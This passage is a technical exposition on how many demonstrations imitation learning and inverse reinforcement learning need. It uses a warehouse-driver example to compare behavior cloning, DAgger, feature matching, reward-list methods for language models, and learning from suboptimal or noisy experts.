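Earlier analyses of cloning gave a factor of RH instead of R because they counted mistakes per step. In 20-step episodes, a mistake rate of 1% per step could mean that the clone goes wrong at every step in 1% of episodes, or just once in each of 20% of them. The second case can lose 20 times as much reward, so a guarantee based on the per-step rate has to cover it. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of episodes that contain any mistake. That share is the same along the driver's routes as along the clone's, because the two coincide until the first mistake. The clone's drift into unfamiliar places therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

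Their proof uses the *logarithmic loss*, which is also the standard loss for training language models to predict the next word. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that a candidate policy gave to the action the expert took. Summed over an episode, it measures how likely the expert's whole sequence of choices was under the candidate. If every candidate is deterministic, this loss and a plain count of mistakes both select a policy that agrees with all the recordings, so the improvement comes from the analysis rather than the loss. The choice of loss matters more when policies are random. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that neither loss is enough to imitate a deterministic expert when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel.

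Foster and colleagues also trained clones on simulated walking and on an Atari game. They varied the episode length and rescaled the rewards so that the expert always earned about the same. The clones' loss did not grow much with episode length in these tasks, but it did in a task that required closing a long string of open brackets in the right order. Longer strings require a more complicated policy, so log|Π| increases with H.

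No algorithm can remove the linear dependence on H when each step can earn up to one point. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner loses on the order of H/N points, even if it can question the expert and knows the transition probabilities.

### A driver who varies her choices

For an expert who acts partly at random, the bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gains a larger term, √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N), up to a constant. The quantity σ² measures how much her random choices affect her return. It is the squared change in her expected return when she chooses an action, averaged over her behaviour and summed over all steps.

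For example, suppose the driver tosses a coin at the first step to choose between a route that earns 20 points and one that earns none. Her expected score is 10 points before the toss and either 20 or 0 after it, so σ² is 100. If she instead tosses a coin at every step to choose between two actions that differ by one point, σ² is 20 × 0.25 = 5. If her options are always equally good, σ² is zero, and the loss again falls as 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor. An optimal expert varies only between equally good actions, so the slow 1/√N rate applies only to experts who sometimes choose worse ones.

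No method can avoid this term in general. The proof uses two candidate experts with slightly different odds of choosing the better route, so the learner must in effect tell apart two coins with slightly different biases. Since σ² can be as large as a constant times H², the number of demonstrations can grow as H²/ε² even when only two policies are possible.

Rajaraman and colleagues' guarantee for random experts improves almost as fast as 1/N. This is compatible with the result above because they average over all the recordings the learner might have received. Suppose 100 recordings show the coin-tossing driver on the good route 45 times. The clone will then take it 45% of the time and earn one point less than she does on average. The recordings are equally likely to show 55 good routes, in which case the clone earns one point more. These gains and losses cancel in the average, although an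 individual clone's average score typically differs from the driver's by about a point.

### Practice and questions

Li and colleagues list an earlier algorithm by Xu and colleagues that replaces some demonstrations with practice. In an unknown environment, it needs on the order of SH³ᐟ²/ε demonstrations and S²AH³/ε² practice episodes. In the warehouse, for ε = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 900 demonstrations and 3.2 million practice episodes, compared with 4,000 demonstrations from the corresponding formula for cloning. The trade makes sense if the company has a simulator and the driver has little time to give demonstrations.

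In their own method, the demonstrations only have to identify the reward. With returns between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations grows as v log|𝓡|/ε², where v is the variance of the expert's return and 𝓡 is the list of candidate rewards. Suppose the company knows that the driver's reward is one of five but doesn't know how slippery the floor is. Then log|𝓡| is 1.6, and v is at most 0.25. For a loss of 5% of the maximum return, the formula gives at most about 160 demonstrations. The corresponding formula for cloning, log|Π|/ε, gives about 5,500 with a separate habit for each step. Both figures leave out constants and other logarithmic factors, and the first assumes that the driver's reward is among the five.

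Asking the driver questions helps when she can easily undo a mistake. In the DAgger algorithm, the cart drives itself while she says what she would do at each step, and the learner trains on her answers. Let μ be the most points that one wrong action can lose if she takes over immediately afterwards. In the dead-end warehouse μ is 20, because even she can't get out. In an ordinary warehouse, a wrong turn might lose two points. Foster and colleagues show that if each step has its own rule, a version of DAgger has a guarantee with μ in place of R, so in the ordinary warehouse its loss could be ten times smaller for the same number of episodes. If one rule covers all the steps, as in most neural networks, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning unless μ is well below one point.

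These comparisons count an episode of 20 answers as one unit. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* instead counts individual answers and analyses a version of DAgger in which the expert answers one question per round. This version provably needs less of the expert's effort than cloning when mistakes are easy to undo.

Questions have another advantage when the learner can't represent the driver's policy. Suppose she chooses between two equally good routes according to her mood, so a small network can't predict which one she will take. The network may still be able to represent how many points each action is worth. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that being able to represent these values is enough for a learner that can question the expert along its own routes, but not in general for one that has only recordings. For a small warehouse,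 their guarantee is only of theoretical interest. It allows for a number of questions proportional to H⁵R⁴/ε⁴, and H⁵R⁴ is about 500 billion here, while 200 answers would reveal the driver's whole policy. In their simulations, the method scored higher than cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Asking the expert questions also matters more if she makes random mistakes and the goal is to match her error-free driving. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of recordings needed can then grow exponentially with the horizon, while the number of rounds of questions needed grows only polynomially.

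### Matching her bad days as well

Two drivers can have the same average return but different distributions of returns. One might earn 10 points every day, while the other earns 20 on half of the days and nothing on the rest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, ask how many demonstrations it takes to reproduce the whole distribution of an expert's returns. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance between these two drivers' returns is 10 points.

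About SAH³/ε² demonstrations are provably enough to estimate the expert's return distribution to within ε under every possible reward at once. The learner forms the estimate for any reward table by adding up the rewards in each recorded episode and listing the totals.

The formula follows from a counting argument. For one known reward, about H²/ε² demonstrations are enough. There are infinitely many reward tables, but rounding each entry to a multiple of ε/(2H) changes a return very little and leaves about (2H/ε)^(SAH) tables. The number of demonstrations needed to be accurate for all of them at once grows with the logarithm of the number of tables, which contributes a factor of SAH. For the warehouse with ε = 1, the formula gives 320,000 demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 400 for a single known reward.

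The SAH³/ε² bound has the same leading factors as the lower bound for the feasible reward set, but the two are largely unrelated, because the first is an upper bound on human demonstrations and the second is a lower bound on environment samples. Lazzati and Metelli prove no lower bound on demonstrations, so fewer may be enough. They also give no efficient way to turn the estimates into a policy when the reward is unknown, even if the learner knows the transition probabilities.

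Matching the distribution can require a policy with memory. If the driver hurries only on days when she has fallen behind, a clone whose actions depend only on the bay and the step will mix her hurried and calm driving. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on 50 small random tasks with five steps and a known reward. With 10,000 demonstrations, ordinary cloning was still 0.068 points away from the expert's distribution, while a version that also kept track of the points earned so far was 0.005 points away.

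### What a copy can't do

All these guarantees are relative to the expert's performance, even if the expert is bad at the task. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can follow any policy, so 773 demonstrations from a poor driver would produce a cart that drives poorly.

Recovering a reward doesn't automatically fix this. Suppose the warehouse has a shortcut that the driver has never tried, so the clone won't try it either. Her route is already optimal under any feasible reward, so planning with such a reward in the same warehouse can't find a route that scores higher. To do better than she does, the learner has to allow that she may make mistakes.

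There is a stronger case for learning a reward when the environment changes, as with the walled-off passage. The driver may have to record several hundred new episodes to restore the clone's guarantee, while a computer with the right reward would only have to learn how the new floor behaves, which takes environment samples but none of her time. However, as the swapped exits showed, her old recordings may not be enough to find that reward.

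## Does the cost still grow with the number of states when the reward has structure?

The warehouse has ten bays, but many tasks have too many states to count. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token texts. Learning to write would be impossible if it took on the order of SH²/ε demonstrations.

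The SH² bound allows the expert's behavior in each state to be unrelated to her behavior in the others. Foster and colleagues avoid the dependence on S by assuming that her policy is on a list of candidates, but one of those candidates has to match her behavior exactly. Another option is to make assumptions about her reward, for example that it depends on a few known features of the state, or that it is one of a million candidates.

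### Scoring the same recordings again

Suppose the learner already knows the driver's reward, which is between 0 and 1 point per step, and wants to estimate how much she earns on average. It adds up the points in each of m recorded episodes and takes the mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, this mean misses her true average by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²/H²). Setting this equal to δ gives

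m = H² log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With H = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 demonstrations. It doesn't contain S because the learner takes only one number from each episode, whether the episode passed through ten bays or through texts that nobody will write again.

A learner that knew the reward could plan with it and wouldn't need the driver. But the learner can also score the same recordings under other rewards. To be right about N rewards at once with 95% probability, it has to limit the chance of error for each to 0.05/N, which replaces log(2/δ) with log(2N/δ). For a million rewards, the number of demonstrations rises from 738 to about 3,500.

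This requires little data unless the number of possible rewards is extremely large, as it is when the reward can be any table. Lazzati and Metelli had to cover so many tables that the logarithm of their number brought back a factor of SAH.

### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state, each between 0 and 1. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values sum to at most 1. In the warehouse, the features might be "at the dock", "in bay 9" and "on the bumpy strip", with weights of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.1.

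Suppose the driver averages 8 steps per episode at the dock, 0.1 in bay 9 and 2 on the bumps. Her average return is then 4.8 − 0.03 − 0.2 = 4.57 points. A cart with the same three averages also earns 4.57 and would match her under any other weights, so the learner doesn't need to know the weights. If each average is off by at most ε, the return is off by at most ε. Estimating all d averages this accurately takes H² log(2d/δ)/(2ε²) demonstrations, by the same argument as for a list of rewards. That is about 960 for three features and 1,570 for 64.

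Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy with the right averages as follows:

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy.
2. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
3. It computes the best policy for these weights and adds it to the collection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the margin is below ε. It then mixes the policies, choosing one at random at the start of each episode, so that the mixture's averages are close to the expert's.

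Their guarantee requires 2d log(2d/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. This grows in proportion to d, because they measure the distance between the two lists of averages as the square root of the sum of squared errors. With d errors adding up, each has to be smaller by a factor of √d, which takes d times as much data. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, only need the largest error to be small, so d enters through a logarithm. They believe that the improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, which corresponds to about 20 steps, the published formulas give:

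| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,500 | 34,500 |
| 64 | 402,000 | 56,500 |
| 640 | 5.2 million | 73,100 |

(The right-hand column assumes that the learner plans exactly and that the recordings are long enough.)

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights under which that policy does worst compared with the expert. The algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In each round, it plans for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which the resulting policy falls furthest behind the expert. The final policy is again a random mixture.

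Their version also assumes that the learner is told whether each feature is good or bad. A cart told that bumps and bay 9 are both bad can take a route with less of both, even if the driver never found it, and so outperform her under every possible choice of weights. With no demonstrations, the same algorithm finds the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

In practice, an algorithm can need far fewer demonstrations than these formulas suggest. Abbeel and Ng tested theirs on grids of 16,384 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each, where 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. It came close to the expert's performance with only a few recorded episodes, far fewer than a method that copied the expert's action in each square. Their formula gives about ten million episodes for a loss of one point out of 100. But the algorithm was given the exact transition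 probabilities, so it didn't have to learn them from the demonstrations.

In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one where the goal was to hit as many other cars as possible. Using features for the lane and the distance to the nearest car, the algorithm reproduced every style. In the collision style, the demonstrator was hitting a car about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The experiment had no true reward for scoring the policies, and the researchers chose each one by inspecting the candidates from 30 rounds of the algorithm.

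The logarithmic growth in d depends on the limit on the weights. If their absolute values could add up to B instead of 1, the same error in the averages could cause a loss B times as large, and the learner would need B² times as many demonstrations. For example, one feature for each of the ten bays is enough to represent any reward that depends only on the bay. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, about 1,200 demonstrations are enough. Allowing a reward of 1 in every bay requires B = 10, and the same argument then gives 120,000. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states when the driver cares about a few things, but it can grow with the number of states, through B, if she may care about every state separately.

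### Recovering every reward or scoring one at a time

Recovering the whole feasible set still takes a number of expert queries proportional to S, even with features. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for *linear MDPs*, in which both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of d known features. The result holds even if the learner can ask about any state and the expert never varies her choices. It is a bound on the number of human answers, unlike the main bounds of Metelli and colleagues.

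The proof uses only one step and one feature. Suppose the driver puts each of a million different parcels on the left or the right shelf. The feature is 1 for left and 0 for right, so the reward is some number θ for left and 0 for right, whatever the parcel. If she always chooses left, every θ of zero or more is feasible. If she puts a single parcel on the right, θ must be at most zero to explain that choice and at least zero to explain the others, so only θ = 0 is feasible. The two feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart. To be right 99% of the time, a learner has to query her choice for roughly 98% of the parcels, because any one of them could be the exception.

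If the learner knows the expert's policy, the dependence on S disappears. The learner can then estimate the feasible set with on the order of H⁵d²/ε² exploration episodes, ignoring logarithms, and no further human input. If the driver's choices in similar states have similar features, the learner needs only one query for each small cluster of states. Assuming only that similar states have similar features isn't enough, because she could still treat two similar parcels differently.

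Under θ = 1, a driver who puts one parcel in a million on the wrong shelf loses only a millionth of a point on average, but the feasible set still excludes this reward. Lazzati and colleagues avoid this problem by using the score from the muffin example, which is how much the expert loses under a given reward. They call it the reward's *(non)compatibility* with her behaviour.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (for "compatibility"), tests one reward at a time. It estimates the driver's return from the demonstrations and the best policy's return from the exploration data, and it accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. With a threshold of ε and estimates accurate to ε, it accepts every feasible reward and rejects every reward under which the driver's return falls more than 2ε short of the best policy's.

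For rewards that are linear in d features, this takes at most on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, which doesn't depend on the number of states S. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for the warehouse with three features and ε = 1 is 24,000 demonstrations, compared with 320,000 for arbitrary reward tables. The bound grows with d instead of log d, at least partly because the weights can differ at every step and add up to much more than 1.

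These demonstration counts are only upper bounds. Lazzati and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H³SA/ε², but it applies only to the number of exploration episodes. They suggest that an existing method could reduce the 320,000 demonstrations to about 900 if the expert is deterministic. They consider linear MDPs too strong an assumption for most real applications, and report no experiments.

### A list of a million rewards

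*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a person answers some questions and the learner must then answer new ones. It treats a complete answer as a single action. This works for text because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, so the learner has no transition probabilities to estimate and only needs to collect human answers.

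They assume that the true reward, which scores every answer to every question between 0 and 1, is on a known list of N candidates. They assume nothing about how the person chooses among correct answers. A list of rewards can be much shorter than a list of policies. Suppose that ten questions have 20 correct answers each. A single reward describes which answers are correct, but the person might use only some of the correct answers to each question, and there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to choose which ones. A list of policies would need an entry for each of these choices, even if she always picked evenly among the answers she uses.

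Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fine-tune a language model on written answers, can fail in this setting. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers. Of these, 101 are correct under the true reward and 100 are correct under the only other candidate reward, with a single answer in common. The person always gives the common answer. A model that assumes people choose evenly among correct answers gives that answer a probability of 1/101 under the true reward and 1/100 under the other. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the wrong reward, and the model's answers are right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it gets. A more flexible model would learn the common answer, but Joshi and colleagues show that such a model can still fail on questions that weren't in its training data.

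Their own method keeps a weight for each candidate reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and the person is always correct, it works like this:

1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, so the total is N.
2. For each question, the learner gives the answer that has the most weight behind it, counting the candidates that accept it.
3. It then sees the person's answer. Candidates that reject her answer drop to zero.
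4. Candidates that accept her answer but reject the learner's double in weight. The others stay as they are.

For example, suppose candidates with a total weight of 50 accept only the learner's answer, candidates with 30 accept only the expert's and candidates with 20 accept both. The 50 drops to zero, the 30 doubles to 60 and the 20 stays the same, so the total falls from 100 to 80. The total can never rise, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the group that doubles never weighs more than the group that drops to zero.

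The true reward's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles every time the learner is wrong, so after M mistakes it is 2ᴹ. The total weight is at most N, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With a million candidates, that is at most 19 mistakes, however many questions there are. The learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong. A simpler rule that takes a majority vote among the remaining candidates can make a number of mistakes proportional to N, because it doesn't increase any weights.

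To answer new questions, the learner runs through the m demonstrations once and then, for each question, uses the weights from a random point in the run. On average, it is wrong at most 19/m of the time, so 190 demonstrations are enough for an average error rate of 10%. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Joshi and colleagues bound the loss by

(16 log N + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this gives about 2,650 demonstrations for a loss of 0.1. With a trillion candidates, the figure rises to about 4,860.

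Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that these growth rates are the best possible. For any N, there is a list of N rewards on which every method needs on the order of (log N + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations, even if the person always gives a correct answer. (If she sometimes gives worse ones, the 1/ε can become 1/ε².)

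Six weights with ten possible values each already give a million candidates. Joshi and colleagues suggest reading log N as roughly the number of parameters, since a parameter stored in 32 bits multiplies the number of candidates by at most 2³². For a neural network with a billion parameters, the formula then gives about 3.5 trillion demonstrations for a loss of 0.1. They call this counting crude and leave a better measure for continuous classes as an open problem.

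Computation is also a problem. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate and searches all possible answers for the one with the most total weight. Viano and colleagues avoid this search by learning how valuable each partial answer is and choosing one token at a time, but their method requires the expert to answer questions about the learner's own drafts.

The result doesn't carry over to a slippery warehouse with an unknown floor. Viano and colleagues prove that in tasks with several steps, a list that contains the true reward isn't enough in general, even if the learner can question the expert. The dead-end warehouse gives some idea why. Even if the learner knows that every step outside the tenth bay earns a point, it can't tell which of the four actions avoids the dead end when it's in a bay that the recordings don't include.

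### More than one answer

Sometimes the learner can give several answers and only the best one counts, as when it submits several programs and a set of tests picks one that works. Joshi and colleagues extend their method to k answers. The learner picks the first answer as before, then picks each further answer to satisfy as much weight as possible among the candidates that reject all its earlier answers. Candidates that accept the person's answer but none of the learner's now grow by a factor of k + 1 instead of 2. The total weight still can't rise, because these candidates gain k times their weight and at least that much weight drops to zero.

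The maximum number of mistakes falls to the base-(k + 1) logarithm of N. With a million candidates, that is 9 mistakes with three answers per question, 6 with nine and 3 with 99. Joshi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The person still gives only one answer to each question.

Chakraborty and Ma find that this saving can disappear if the person isn't always optimal and one set of answers has to do as well as she does under every candidate reward at once. At high accuracy, the number of demonstrations then grows with log N for any k.

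### If the true reward isn't on the list

These guarantees cover only rewards that the features or the list can express. Suppose the driver also avoids waiting in bay 6, because the noise disturbs an office next door, and no feature records this. A cart could match her averages for the dock, bay 9 and the bumps and still wait in bay 6 for half the day. More recordings would make the three averages more precise but would not show that she avoids bay 6.

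The loss is limited if some reward in the class is close to the true one. If the two differ by at most η at every step, any policy's returns under them differ by at most Hη. The close reward can overstate the cart's return by Hη and understate the driver's by Hη, so the cart can lose up to 2Hη more than the guarantee allows. With 20 steps and η = 0.05, that is up to two points, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. Syed and Schapire's guarantee contains a term of this form, and Abbeel and Ng give a similar one.

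A longer list of candidates makes a large gap less likely and requires few extra demonstrations. By Joshi and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of candidates adds about 110 demonstrations for a loss of 0.1, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about 1,100. But no candidate will include noise unless somebody thinks of it.

Demonstrations provide a partial check on whether the list of candidates includes the true reward. If the person is always correct and every candidate's weight drops to zero, the true reward was not on the list. But a surviving candidate doesn't prove that the true reward was on the list, because a wrong candidate also survives if every answer she gave is correct under it.

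## What happens when the human makes mistakes?

Suppose the driver takes the long way round bay 9 every day. She may be keeping clear of the people who work there, or she may not know that the short way is open. The lower bounds for IRL assume an optimal expert, which rules out ignorance, along with habit and bad planning. Without that assumption, the learner has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it from behaviour that depends on both.

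### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair of a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly the policy she follows. The paper assumes that the learner already knows her policy and the environment perfectly, so further demonstrations would provide no new information.

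Several very different pairs are compatible with the driver's detour:

| What she wants | How she plans | What the cart does if it plans well for that reward |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the dock without disturbing anybody | Well | Avoids bay 9 |
| To disturb people and stay away from the dock | She always picks the worst plan for her own aims | Drives into bay 9 |
| Nothing at all | She takes this route whatever she wants | Anything |
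| To take exactly the actions that she takes | She looks one step ahead | Copies her |

Every reward function is possible, because for each one some planner ignores the reward and outputs her policy. Watching an optimal expert in a second warehouse can rule out some rewards, but it doesn't help here, because a planner can also output whatever she does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. It implies that whatever policy the learner chooses, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. In the warehouse, where returns lie between −20 and 20, that is at least 20 points out of 40.

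### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Preferring simple explanations, the usual answer to a problem like this, does little to rule out the empty explanation that the driver wants nothing and takes this route anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits. Applying its planner to its reward produces the driver's policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more bits. Another few bits turn the policy into the empty explanation, which is therefore always nearly as short as the shortest one.

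Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is much longer, though they label this part of the argument a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person has to include how much each such bias shifts each choice, and her behaviour alone doesn't show which part of a choice is bias.

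The argument for the fully reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward explain the driver's behaviour, then so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward, and describing them takes only two extra minus signs. Even a few bits can matter, because the standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight with each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about 1,000. But which description is shorter depends on the programming language, so the prior isn't guaranteed to favour the sensible one.

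People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. For example, most people assume that a driver who hits a shelf didn't mean to. The most common such assumption in IRL is *noisy rationality*, under which people take better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the driver who always picks her worst plan. The impossibility result therefore applies to a learner that assumes nothing, and the practical question is how much error a slightly wrong assumption causes.

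Other evidence can replace part of the assumption. A learner could watch the driver on tasks where it knows her reward, work out how she plans, and apply that to tasks where it doesn't. This works only if she plans the same way in both, which is also an assumption. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

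### Matching somebody who is often wrong

A learner that only has to perform as well as the person can avoid the question of what she meant to do. It still pays for her mistakes, in demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma study this cost for tasks in which a person answers questions and the true reward is one of N candidates. Let Δ be the gap between her average score and the best possible one. If the learner returns one answer to each question, the number of demonstrations it needs is of order

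(log N + log(1/δ)) × (1/ε + Δ/ε²).

If the person acts optimally, Δ is zero and only the 1/ε term from the previous section remains. An upper bound by Joshi and colleagues already had the same form as the full formula. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the Δ/ε² term is unavoidable, and that the whole formula is the best possible if the list of candidates is long enough.

With a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 1,800 demonstrations if the human is always right. That rises to about 11,000 if she scores Δ = 0.05 below the best possible, and to about 39,000 if Δ = 0.2. Once Δ is larger than ε, her mistakes account for more than half of the demonstrations needed.

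Chakraborty and Ma explain the extra term with a single question that has two possible answers, a and b. Only one is right, and the learner doesn't know which. The person gives the right answer with probability ½ + 2ε, so with ε = 0.01 she is right 52% of the time. A learner that picks at random is right 50% of the time, which is 0.02 below her score and therefore too low. To do better, it has to find out which answer she gives more often, just as one would estimate which way a biased coin leans. If it goes with the majority of her answers, it needs about 3,400 demonstrations to be 99% sure.

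A learner that may return two answers can return both a and b. One of them is always right, so the learner needs no demonstrations for this question. In general, it only has to include a good answer among those it returns, rather than measure which answer is slightly more common. This is a coverage problem, like the unrecorded bays. Chakraborty and Ma prove that with two or more answers, the number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε however bad the person is. For two answers and the same million candidates, their bound is about 7,500 demonstrations, including constants.

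The saving requires a way to recognise the better answer, such as a set of tests. The tests supply information about the reward that the demonstrations would otherwise have to contain. A cart in bay 4 can't go both north and east, so the driver's mistakes still have their full effect there.

### Slips during a long episode

The target can also be higher than the person's actual performance. Sriraman and colleagues assume that at each step the expert does what she intends with probability 1 − η and otherwise slips, and they ask how much data it takes to match the reward she would earn without slips. For a task of H steps, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as (1 − η)^−(H+2). With a 10% slip rate, this factor is about 10 for 20 steps and 1.7 billion for 200 steps.

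Such an exponential factor can arise when every slip takes the cart somewhere the driver would never go on purpose. Then only recordings without an earlier slip show what she does at a late step of her intended route. About 12% of 20-step recordings reach the end without a slip, but only one in 1.4 billion 200-step recordings does. If the cart drives itself and the driver says at each step what she would do, her slips no longer change where the cart goes, and the factor disappears.

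The questions still have a cost that depends on the length of the episode. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in some problems any learner that can question the expert needs on the order of

ηH / ((1 − η)²ε²)

episodes of questions, even if only two policies are possible and the learner knows the slip rate and what slips look like. For a slip rate of 10%, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 250 episodes, leaving out constants, and it doubles if the episode is twice as long. Their general algorithm needs a number that grows as H², so the true dependence lies somewhere between H and H².

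These hard problems arise only when the expert varies her choices and her slips often produce an action she seldom chooses on purpose, so the slips hide her deliberate choices. If she always intends the same action in the same situation, and her slips are spread thinly over many other actions, a method from Sriraman and colleagues can treat her most common action as the intended one. The number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the horizon, and it doesn't need to know the slip rate in advance. They note that without some assumption of this kind, the learner may be unable to tell the intended behaviour from the slips, which is a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

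A practical version of the new method was tested on language models, with one model as the expert and another as the learner. In the first task, the expert added 31 numbers and kept only the remainder after division by 7, writing out each intermediate step. It had a 20% chance of making a mistake at each token, and after its first mistake it wrote nonsense. Ordinary cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while the new method reached perfect accuracy. In the second task, which used school mathematics problems, the noisy expert got no answers right, and only one of the five methods learned anything useful from it.

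### What a worse driver reveals

A suboptimal expert takes some actions that an optimal one never takes, and these actions are informative if the learner knows roughly how much reward she loses by taking them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds such experts to the feasible-set problem. For each one, the learner knows a number ξ, the most reward that her policy can lose compared with the optimal expert's.

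In the breakfast example, the choices are a muffin, a cake and a bad soup, and the optimal expert always takes the muffin. A reward of 1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 0.99 for the soup was feasible. Suppose a second person always takes the cake, and the learner knows that this is at most 0.05 worse than taking the muffin. If the muffin is worth 1, the cake must then be worth at least 0.95, so the learner can reject the reward that gave the cake −1. Considering only the muffin and the cake, the new information rules out about 95% of the previously feasible reward pairs. But neither person takes the soup, so the learner still can't tell that it is bad.

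If the second person takes the cake only one time in ten and loses at most 0.05 on average, the cake could be up to 0.5 worse than the muffin. In general, the limit on how bad an action can be is ξ divided by how often she takes it. The learner therefore has to estimate her frequencies, which it never had to do for an optimal expert. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of times the learner has to observe each extra person can grow in proportion to

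(ξ/π_min)² × S log(1/δ) / (π_min ε²),

where π_min is the probability of her rarest action and ξ is less than π_min. With ten states, π_min = 0.25, ξ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and without constants, that is about 2,900 observations. This lower bound contains 1/ε², unlike the 400 queries for an optimal driver. The extra drivers shrink the feasible set, but the learner has to watch them for a long time to find out exactly by how much.

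Poiani and colleagues still require one optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops this requirement and keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator loses no more than her stated limit. The result can be accurate if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour, or if the demonstrators are all poor but in different ways, so that together they rule out each wrong reward.

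The experiment on a 20 × 20 grid tests the case where all the demonstrators are poor. The grid has 20 portals that act as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knows only one of them. The learner gets 100 recordings from each person and chooses a reward. It is scored by how much the truly optimal policy would lose under that reward. Averaged over 20 random maps, the loss is 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled recordings, only improves from 0.564 to 0.550. For any given portal, 19 of the 20 people walk past the entrance, so the pooled data make the portal look worthless.

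A similar test with a language model used five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

Both methods get around the impossibility result because somebody gives the learner a limit on how far from optimal each person is. The demonstrations don't contain this information. If the limit is too low, the method rejects the true reward, and if it is too high, the method rejects almost nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests starting with a high limit and lowering it while checking the results, which requires another way to judge them.

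### How often she errs

If a noisily rational driver prefers north to east, how often she errs shows by how much, as in the earlier examples with λ = 1:

| North is better by | A perfect driver goes north | A noisy driver goes north |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 62% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% |

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that, for any number of candidate rewards, there is a choice between two actions where a noisy expert's policy identifies the reward completely and a perfect expert's policy gives no information about it. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the noisy expert's exact choice probabilities, but in practice the learner has to estimate them. It takes about 50 observed choices to tell a reward difference of 2 between the actions from one of 0.5 with 99% confidence, and about 550 to tell 0.5 from 0.1.

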